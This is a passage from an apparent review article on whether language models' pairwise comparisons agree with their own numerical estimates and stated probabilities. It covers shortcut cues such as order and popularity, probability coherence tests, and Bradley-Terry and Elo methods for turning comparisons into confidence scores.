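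- internal consistency, the share of comparisons that matched the order of the model's numbers

For example, a model might give the Danube's length as 2,900 km and the Rhine's as 1,200 km, and then name the Rhine as longer. The numbers are in the right order but the comparison is wrong, so the two don't match. If the model had also given the Rhine the higher figure, the numbers and the comparison would match, but both would be wrong.

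Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy, so the models would have made fewer mistakes by choosing the claim they had given the higher number. The smallest models' comparisons were barely better than guesses. When the two accuracies differ, the numbers and comparisons must disagree on some pairs. If the numbers are right on 80% of pairs and the comparisons on 65%, they disagree on at least 15% and at most 55%.

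Larger models did better on comparisons, but they did not always give more accurate numbers. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did worse on comparisons, so lack of knowledge can't explain their errors on comparisons.

Some of the gap probably comes from the method. The researchers asked for each number in three ways and kept the reply that the model was most confident in. If a reply contained several numbers, they took the one closest to the truth. They did neither for the comparisons. For cities, the prompts requesting a number also specified the metropolitan area, while those requesting a comparison did not, so a model could answer both correctly and still appear inconsistent.

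### What the comparisons followed instead

The method can't explain why the comparisons depended on cues that have nothing to do with size. Lehmann and colleagues examined three:

- order, meaning which item the prompt named first
- popularity, measured mainly by page views on Wikipedia and related sites
- word association, meaning how closely an item's name is linked to words like "tallest" and "big" as opposed to "shortest" and "tiny"

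They used word embeddings to measure word association. Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The 33-metre Red Fort in Delhi scores higher on this measure than Colonius, a 266-metre tower in Cologne, so a model that relied on word association would get that pair wrong.

Popularity and association often point to the right answer, which makes their effects hard to isolate. The better-known country has the larger population in 68% of the pairs, so a model could do fairly well by choosing the better-known one. For chemical elements, the better-known one has the higher atomic number in only 24% of the pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and oxygen are more familiar.

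The researchers therefore built a balanced subset. They recorded whether each of the three cues favoured the right answer, and whether the model's own numbers did. These four yes/no properties have 16 combinations. The researchers counted the questions in the rarest combination and sampled that many from each of the others. In the resulting subset, popularity favours the right answer exactly half the time, regardless of whether the other cues or the model's numbers favour it.

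They then calculated a risk ratio for each property, which is the model's accuracy when the property favours the right answer divided by its accuracy when it doesn't. If a model is right on 80 of 100 questions when the larger item is in the position the model picks more often, and on 40 of 100 when the larger item is in the other position, the risk ratio for order is 2. A ratio of 1 means the property makes no difference. Ratios from different models are hard to compare, because the same 10-point rise gives a ratio of 1.25 from 40% to 50% but only 1.13 from 80% to 90%.

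Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3 1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. Both of these effects appeared in models of all sizes, but they are small enough that an unmeasured cue could account for them. The ratio for the models' own numbers rose with model size to about 1.5. In most of the small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than the numbers.

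The three cues alone also predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did, but the numbers were better predictors for the larger models. This test slightly favoured the cues, because the researchers fitted the cue-based prediction to a sample of each model's choices but did not adjust the numbers.

### When larger models use their numbers

Lehmann and colleagues looked at cases where the cues and the model's own numbers favoured different items, to see which the model followed. Larger models tended to follow their numbers when the two numbers were far apart, close to the truth and stable across wordings. In the smallest models, the size of the gap between the numbers made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that larger models choose strategically between knowledge and shortcuts, and that this explains why they do better than smaller ones even when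 their numbers are no more accurate.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the model always adds the two influences together, as in the earlier formula for position bias, and the stronger one determines its answer. Such a model wouldn't choose between strategies, but it would still follow its numbers in just those cases where they clearly favor one claim. Larger models would differ only in giving their numbers more weight. The researchers call this part of their analysis descriptive, and it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

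Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning raised both pairwise accuracy and internal consistency by 5 to 9 percentage points. In the 8 and 32 billion parameter versions, the effects of all three cues became negligible. Consistency was still far from perfect. For example, when asked directly, Qwen3 32B gave heights of 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 metres for Grand Colombier. When reasoning about which was lower, it recalled heights of 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. The choice contradicted the numbers it had given before but agreed with the ones in its reasoning. Mismatches like this occur because the model uses the numbers it recalls, but those numbers change between prompts. In other cases, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce figures to support it.

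### Popularity as a shortcut

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, traced how these shortcuts arise during training. Models first chose the item whose name they had seen more often, then the item in a certain position, and only later the correct one. When asked which country has the larger area, OLMo 2 1B and 7B never got past choosing by position, but the 13B and 32B versions did. The researchers also trained small models on text that mentioned all countries about equally often. These models showed a weaker frequency stage and learned the task sooner, so uneven name frequencies are at least one cause of the frequency shortcut.

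Comparisons are sometimes more accurate than numbers. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two OLMo models how popular various people, places and products were. The models scored each item from 0 to 1,000 and also compared every pair of items of the same type. The researchers turned the comparisons into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, then checked the scores and the ranking against how often each name appeared in the training data. The average rank correlation was 0.61 for the scores and 0.74 for the comparisons with the 7B model, and 0.75 and 0.80 with the 32B model.

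Two differences from Lehmann and colleagues' test may explain the contrast. First, a model that simply picks the familiar name will do well on questions about popularity. Second, each item's rank came from comparisons with 399 others, while its score was an average of only three replies. Lehmann and colleagues judged every comparison separately. Hundreds of comparisons together can give a better ranking than the model's numbers, even if single comparisons are less reliable than those numbers.

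Models can also choose a famous wrong answer when they know the correct one. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave models questions with four possible answers and varied how famous the wrong ones were. The models chose among four options rather than two, but this similarly tests whether a model's choice matches the answer it gives without options. Five open models first answered questions without options. When they then chose from four options in which every wrong answer was more famous than the correct one, they were right on only 52% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

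That drop shows that a model's choice can contradict its free answer. It doesn't show that fame was the reason, because the paper doesn't report how the models did on the same questions with obscure wrong answers. On the full set of questions, fame made little difference to several open models. Llama 3 8B was right on 45.5% of questions when all the wrong answers were more famous than the correct one, and on 44.9% when all were less famous. Almost every error in the first condition went to a more famous option, but this isn't evidence that fame mattered, because there were no other wrong options to choose. Larger models provide better evidence that it did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.7% with famous wrong answers and 67.3% with obscure ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% and 64.6%.

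### Are stated probabilities consistent with one another?

The order of a model's stated probabilities can serve as a standard for its comparisons only if the probabilities make sense together. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and of combinations of each pair, with every question in its own prompt. They then put the answers into formulas that must equal zero. One of these is

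P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The probability of "A or B" equals the probability of A plus the probability of B without A, because "A or B" is true either when A is true or when B is true without A. If a day has a 50% chance of being rainy and a 20% chance of being cold but not rainy, it must have a 70% chance of being rainy or cold.

All four models' answers departed from zero, though those of the larger model in each family departed less. The departures were largest for formulas with more plus signs than minus signs, as they are for people. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that each estimate is pulled towards the middle, as if the model combined a small sample of evidence with a prior expectation of about 50%. With a sample of eight and a weak prior, the average estimate for a true probability p is 0.8p + 0.1. The three probabilities above become 50%, 26% and 66%, and the formula gives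 10 points instead of zero.

Formulas that add as many probabilities as they subtract can fail to reveal the same error. For example, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must also equal zero. If the chance of rain is 50%, of cold 40%, of both 20% and of either 70%, the pull changes these values to 50%, 42%, 26% and 66%, and the total is still zero. A model's numbers can therefore pass one test of coherence and fail another.

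This kind of error doesn't change the order of the claims if the pull is equally strong for each one. For example, it moves 20%, 50% and 70% to 26%, 50% and 66%. The new numbers break the rules of probability, but they rank the claims in the same order as the original, coherent probabilities.

An error that depends on a claim's wording can change which claim ranks as more likely. *Beyond Calibration* tested JEV on texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. On average, JEV's probability for "the label is X" was 4.7 points too high, and its probability for "the label is either Y or Z" was 4.3 points too low. If two claims of these kinds were equally likely, errors of that size would make JEV's probability for the single-label claim 9 points higher than for the other.

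The paper also compared yes/no questions about each label with a multiple-choice question that listed all three. The probabilities for the same label differed by an average of 9 points for JEV and 13 for Qwen3.8 27B. Rescaling the yes/no probabilities to add up to 100% did not remove the difference. Random variation cannot explain it for JEV, whose answers to the same question differed by only about 1 point. This result shows that putting options side by side can change a model's probabilities, although the test used a list of three labels rather than a pairwise comparison.

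### Seven recent models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested more capable models on the law of total probability. Under this law, a claim's probability is the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is.

One of Potash's items asks whether a fictional textile plant will close. Three news sources have reported on it, and each source is either careful or careless. Given their track records, the probability that one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

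0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate prompt and compared the model's direct answer with its decomposition, the answer implied by its other answers. If a model gave these figures for the parts but a direct answer of 0.35, the gap would be 4.3 percentage points, or about 0.20 in log-odds. The test measures only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model could pass with figures that were all wrong.

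A gap might reflect a real inconsistency or just an unstable answer that changes with the wording. To tell these apart, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that..." and "How likely is it that...". If an item's gaps are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average zero, and the model is only unstable. If they are +0.3, +0.4 and +0.5, the model is inconsistent in all three wordings.

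Averaging three wordings reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Potash therefore estimates the variance between wordings, σ², and subtracts the part that remains in an average of three:

(lasting incoherence)² = average of (each item's mean gap)² − σ²/3.

If the result is negative, it counts as zero. In the second example, the mean gap is 0.4 and the variance is 0.01, so the lasting part is the square root of 0.16 − 0.003, or still about 0.40. In the first example, nothing remains. The actual estimates pool 83 cases for each model. These are the results, with the third and fourth columns in log-odds:

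| Model | Average gap, percentage points | Variation between wordings | Lasting incoherence (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
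| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave answers that were, on average, within about 2 points of the values implied by their own decompositions. Separating noise from lasting incoherence matters most for GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose answers varied about equally with the wording. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several replies would shrink them, whereas Gemini's would largely remain. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly consistent on most items but repeatedly inconsistent on a few. The intervals are too wide to distinguish many of the models from their neighbours in the table.

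All seven models were nearly coherent on simple calculations with every number supplied. The gaps were largest when the evidence used words like "usually" and the claim combined several parts. On those items, the average gap in log-odds was 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.16 even for GPT-6.1 Sol. Averaging over easier items would make every model look more coherent.

Potash had the true probability for every item, and larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). Some of this correlation is inevitable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is therefore a sign of an unreliable answer even when the truth is unknown, but it doesn't show which answer is unreliable. When the gap was large, the decomposition was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

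Longer reasoning did not predict smaller gaps. The two most coherent models wrote the least, although they also differ from the others in training and settings. A better test compares the three wordings of the same question, which holds the model and the difficulty fixed. Models were no more coherent on the wordings that made them reason longer. This is consistent with the benefit Lehmann and colleagues found, because they compared some reasoning with none, while Potash compared longer reasoning with shorter.

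### From coherent numbers to comparisons

If a model's probabilities were coherent and its comparisons always followed them, its comparisons would also be coherent, with no cycles or conjunction errors. Potash's results support the view that some models' probabilities are coherent. Potash never asked models which of two claims was more likely, so the results can't show whether comparisons follow the probabilities. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, models' comparisons often didn't follow their probabilities. Wolfram and Schein similarly found that GPT-4o was inconsistent across different kinds of prompt.

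A model's probabilities don't always settle which of two claims it ranks as more likely. With a typical gap of 2 points between its direct answer and its answer through a decomposition, a model would still rank a 70% claim above a 40% claim, but it could easily swap claims at 50% and 51%. Potash found that the lasting incoherence varied mostly from item to item, which can reorder close claims, whereas a gap that was the same for every claim would preserve the ranking.

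Studies of decisions give some reason to expect that stronger models' comparisons will match their stated probabilities better. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for probabilities and decisions in simplified medical diagnosis tasks. They tested whether any set of goals could lead a nearly rational person with those probabilities to make those decisions. The stated probabilities did not fully account for the decisions, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent descriptions of a problem changed how probable an outcome had to be before weaker models acted on it, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

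Acting on a single probability is easier than ranking two, however, because errors affect a decision only near the point where the best action changes. Probabilities of 80% and 90% can lead to the same treatment, so a model could confuse them without making a worse decision. Comparing two claims with those probabilities would expose the confusion. Potash's items would suit this test because their true probabilities are known. A researcher could ask the model which of two fictional plants is more likely to close and, whenever the answer contradicted the model's numbers, check whether the answer or the numbers gave the correct order.

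## Can comparisons be turned into useful confidence scores?

Someone with 250 answers from a language model and time to check only 50 needs to know which are most likely to be wrong. The model's own ratings are often too coarse for this, and a single comparison covers only two answers. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore had models make thousands of comparisons and combined them into a score for each answer. These scores identified wrong answers better than a single rating did, but for most models they were only slightly better than repeated ratings.

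### From comparisons to scores

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers every question in a set of 250.
2. The researchers pair each question with another chosen at random, and show the model both questions with its answers.
3. They ask which question it is more confident of having answered correctly, and repeat this until they have paired each question with 15 others.
4. An algorithm converts the wins and losses into scores, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1.

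This makes 3,750 comparisons, about 12% of what it would take to compare every pair once.

The Bradley-Terry model is one way to do the last step. If θ is a question's score, the chance that A wins a comparison with B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(A) − θ(B)))).

Suppose a language model compares each pair of three questions ten times. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times and A beats C 8 times, so A has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5. The best-fitting scores make each question's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Scores of 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C do this. They imply that A beats B 68% of the time and C 82% of the time, which gives A 15 expected wins in its 20 comparisons. A question that won every comparison would get an infinite score, so Shrivastava and colleagues penalize large scores.

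Elo updating, which Arpad Elo developed for rating chess players, handles one comparison at a time. In the version that Shrivastava and colleagues use, every question starts at 1000. Before each comparison, the eventual winner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((loser's score − winner's score)/400)).

The winner then gains 400 × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number. (An equation in the paper's text reverses the sign of the exponent, but the algorithm has it right.) An unexpected win therefore moves the scores more than an expected one:

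| Comparison | Winner's predicted chance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| A beats B | 50% | 1200 | 800 | 1000 |
| B beats C | 24% | 1200 | 1104 | 696 |
| A beats C | 95% | 1221 | 1104 | 675 |

If C had beaten A in the last comparison, the verdicts would have formed a cycle and the final scores would have been 1104 for B, 1075 for C and 821 for A. But if the algorithm had processed the same verdicts starting with "B beats C", C would have come first and B last, so the ranking would depend only on the order of processing. A smaller multiplier reduces this problem, and chess ratings typically use 10 to 40 instead of 400. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) supplements its Elo ratings with Bradley-Terry scores because the latter don't depend on the order of the comparisons.

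Shrivastava and colleagues also tried TrueSkill, which resembles Elo but tracks how uncertain each score is. The choice of algorithm made little difference to their results.

### How much the scores helped

To measure how useful a set of scores is, the researchers sort the answers from most to least confident. They calculate the accuracy of the top answer, the top two, and so on, then average the results. Suppose three of four answers are right. If the wrong one is ranked last, the accuracies are 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, and the average is 94%. If it is ranked first, the average is 48%. Random ranking would give 75% on average, the same as the share of right answers.

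The five models answered multiple-choice questions from 14 datasets, on subjects including medicine, law, chemistry and common sense. The table compares three sources of scores: one direct rating per answer, repeated sampling (in which the model answers and rates each question 15 times), and comparisons. The last two columns use another measure, the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one. All figures are percentages, and those for comparisons use the best algorithm for each model:

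| Model | Accuracy: one rating | Accuracy: repeated sampling | Accuracy: comparisons | Right above wrong: repeated sampling | Right above wrong: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 77.4 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 73.0 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 77.4 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 72.6 | 71.3 |

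On the accuracy measure, comparisons score an average of 3.5 points higher than a single rating and 1.7 points higher than repeated sampling. The second figure is fairer because comparisons and repeated sampling both use 15 queries per question. More than half of that 1.7-point gain comes from Llama, and without Llama the average gain is 0.9 points.

In the last two columns, however, repeated sampling does better than comparisons for three of the five models, and without Llama it leads by about half a point on average. This measure isolates the quality of the ranking better than the accuracy measure does. Accuracy also depends on how many answers are right, and repeated sampling can settle on different answers. The results are good evidence that comparisons hold information about correctness, but weak evidence that they hold more of it than repeated ratings do.

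The advantage also varied by subject. For Llama, comparisons scored 45% on graduate-level science questions, against 36% for single ratings and 29% for repeated sampling. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, repeated sampling scored 92% and comparisons 87%. Asking GPT-4o to explain each choice lowered its average from 87.2% to 86.8%, partly because it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

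Shrivastava and colleagues report no swap test. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to raw comparisons can be a problem when a judge has a position bias. Random pairing cancels only part of this bias. Suppose the prompts list each question before its randomly drawn partner, and a model always picks the first. Each question then wins its own 15 comparisons and loses whenever it is drawn as a partner. A question drawn 11 times would win 58% of its comparisons and one drawn 19 times would win 44%, so the algorithm would rank the questions even though the model had ignored their content. Position bias can't explain the gains in accuracy, because the draws have nothing to do with which answers are right. If anything, it would have made the gains smaller.

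The paper mentions "occasional circular preferences" but gives no rate. It could have reported one, since 3,750 random comparisons among 250 questions should include around 4,000 sets of three questions in which the model compared all three pairs.

### Tests on other models

No published study appears to have repeated the whole test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025), asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B much the same question. The models chose between the two questions before answering either, and the researchers scored each choice separately instead of combining many choices.

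On school mathematics, when GPT-4.1-mini got exactly one of two questions right, its comparison had picked that question 75% of the time. Its numerical ratings put right answers above wrong ones only 53% of the time. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, ratings did better, at 67% against 47% for comparisons. Averaged over six datasets, comparisons scored 65% and ratings 63%, although the two tests used different samples of pairs. Single comparisons were therefore about as informative as single ratings, which suggests that much of Shrivastava and colleagues' gain over single ratings came from combining many judgments.

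GPT-4.1-mini chose the first question 55% of the time, and Steyvers and colleagues conclude that order had little influence. But as with GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts on summaries, a model can pick the first option about half the time and still often change its choice when the order is swapped.

Comparisons have also done worse than ratings from a newer model. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to link anonymous online accounts to their owners. GPT-5.2 rated its confidence in each proposed match, while GPT-5 mini compared the matches two at a time and chose the more plausible, which is close to asking which of two claims is more likely. At a cut-off where 90% of accepted matches were correct, GPT-5.2's ratings found 8.7% of the true matches and the scores from comparisons found 3.6%. But a smaller model made the comparisons, so the test doesn't show which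 method is better for a given model.

An older result favours comparisons more clearly. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Raina and Gales of 658 reading questions. In that study, difficulty scores from GPT-3.5's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the actual difficulties, compared with 0.18 for direct judgments of difficulty.

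### What the scores conceal

Bradley-Terry scores can completely hide a cycle. Suppose question A beats question B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 7 of 10 comparisons. Each question wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although one question in each pair wins 70% of the time. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the language model was equally sure of all three answers.

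Comparing only some of the pairs can make matters worse. If the researcher never compares A with C, the other two results fit the ranking A, B, C, and the scores predict that A will beat C 84% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the ranking becomes B, C, A. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the true win rates don't fit a single set of scores, the long-run Elo ratings depend on how often each pair is compared. Shrivastava and colleagues' random pairing avoids favouring particular pairs, but a method that mostly compares closely ranked answers could produce a different ranking from the same model.

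The scores also contain no information about how confident the model is overall. Any set of comparisons has as many wins as losses, whether the model is right on 95% of the questions or 30%. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) overlooks this when measuring overconfidence. The paper tests six models on questions about 37 programming languages, rescales their comparison scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts each model's accuracy from its average score. Weak models look overconfident on this measure, and strong ones can look underconfident. But if every model's average score is near 0.5, that pattern will appear however confident the models are.

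Converting a score into a probability requires some answers already known to be right or wrong. If 60% of those with scores near 0.4 are right, a new answer with that score has about a 60% chance of being right.

### Checking that the scores mean something

The simplest check is whether the scores reproduce the win rates they were fitted to. In the 70% cycle, they clearly don't. This check is only informative when the comparisons form loops. If the data include only A–B and B–C, some set of scores always fits perfectly, whatever an A–C comparison would have shown.

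Predicting pairs left out of the fit is a harder test, and scores fitted to the 70% cycle fail it badly. Passing it doesn't prove that a single scale exists. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that results from real games violate the Bradley-Terry model, yet Elo ratings predict them well. A ranking can be useful for prediction even if it leaves out some systematic cycles or blends several orderings.

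Repeating the comparisons shows how much of a ranking is random. When Denney and DiGiuseppe sent JEV 493 identical requests a second time, it picked the same winner in 98.6% of them. Reversing the order of the two texts changed almost 9% of its verdicts, but the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.98 because each score averages many comparisons. If there are too few comparisons to separate two items, a researcher can leave them unranked. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this by calculating a range of possible ranks for each item.

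Stable scores could still measure something other than confidence, so it matters whether they correlate with correctness. In *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two problems was harder, without solving them. On 1,876 algebra problems, the resulting scores correlated with human difficulty labels at 0.8 or higher. The two models' scores agreed closely, and reversing 10% of the verdicts at random barely changed them. Yet the problems each model got wrong were not necessarily the ones it ranked hardest, because the models had ranked problems by a shared idea of difficulty rather than by their own chance of success.

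### Does training reveal an ordering or create one?

Training can make a model's comparisons more consistent, as REPAIR did by adding consistent comparisons to the training data. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried removing contradictory ones instead. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, judged pairs of chatbot responses in both orders. For each instruction, the researchers drew a graph with an arrow for each verdict, treating a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. They then found groups of responses connected by cycles, ranked the responses in each group by number of wins, and discarded every verdict that disagreed with this ranking. About 80% of the data remained.

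They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on either the full or the filtered data, and tested it on responses from seven other chatbots. Non-transitivity here means the share of responses that belong to a cyclic group:

| Judge | Non-transitivity | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 81.5% | |
| Qwen2.5-Max (the teacher) | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Trained on all data | 64.3% | 66.5% |
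| Trained on filtered data | 50.5% | 67.1% |

Removing a random 20% of the data left non-transitivity about the same, so the improvement came from which verdicts the filter removed. The improvement was much smaller, about 3 points, when the prompt allowed ties.

These percentages don't measure how often cycles occur, because a single cycle can put all seven responses in one group. Position bias alone can also create such a group, since verdicts that flip with the order count as ties. When swapping the order changes the verdict, the filter discards at least one of the two verdicts, so some of the fall from 64.3% to 50.5% may reflect weaker position bias rather than a more coherent ranking of the responses.

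Agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points, while non-transitivity fell by almost 14. Filtering may have uncovered a better ordering that the model already had, or training may have taught the model to follow an arbitrary ordering more consistently. One might expect a larger rise in agreement if the first explanation were right, but human judgments are a noisy standard. Yu and colleagues cite a 65.7% rate of agreement between annotators, so there was little room for improvement.

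Steyvers and colleagues' experiment comes closer to separating these possibilities, because they derived the training targets from each model's own behaviour. They sampled ten answers to every question and counted how many matched the most common one. They then trained the model to choose, from each pair of questions, the one it had answered more consistently. Since the targets were based on a single count per question, they could not contain cycles.

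In GPT-4.1-mini, the training improved judgments about new questions, and also about medicine, law and common misconceptions, which were not in the training data. On those subjects, the model picked the question it answered more consistently 7 percentage points more often than before, and the question it answered correctly 5 points more often. These gains on questions it had never trained on are evidence that the training partly revealed something already in the model.

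Training on comparisons did not make the model's numerical ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones, nor did training on ratings improve its comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines, not as two ways of expressing the same uncertainty. Alternatively, both may draw on the same internal information, but the model has to learn separately how to express it in each format.

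Compared with training on one task, training on both together improved ratings and comparisons in GPT-4.1-mini. In Llama 3.1 70B, it improved the ratings but made the comparisons worse, and the share that favoured the more consistently answered question fell from 69% to 66%. So even when training makes a model's comparisons more accurate, its numerical ratings may still rank the same answers differently.
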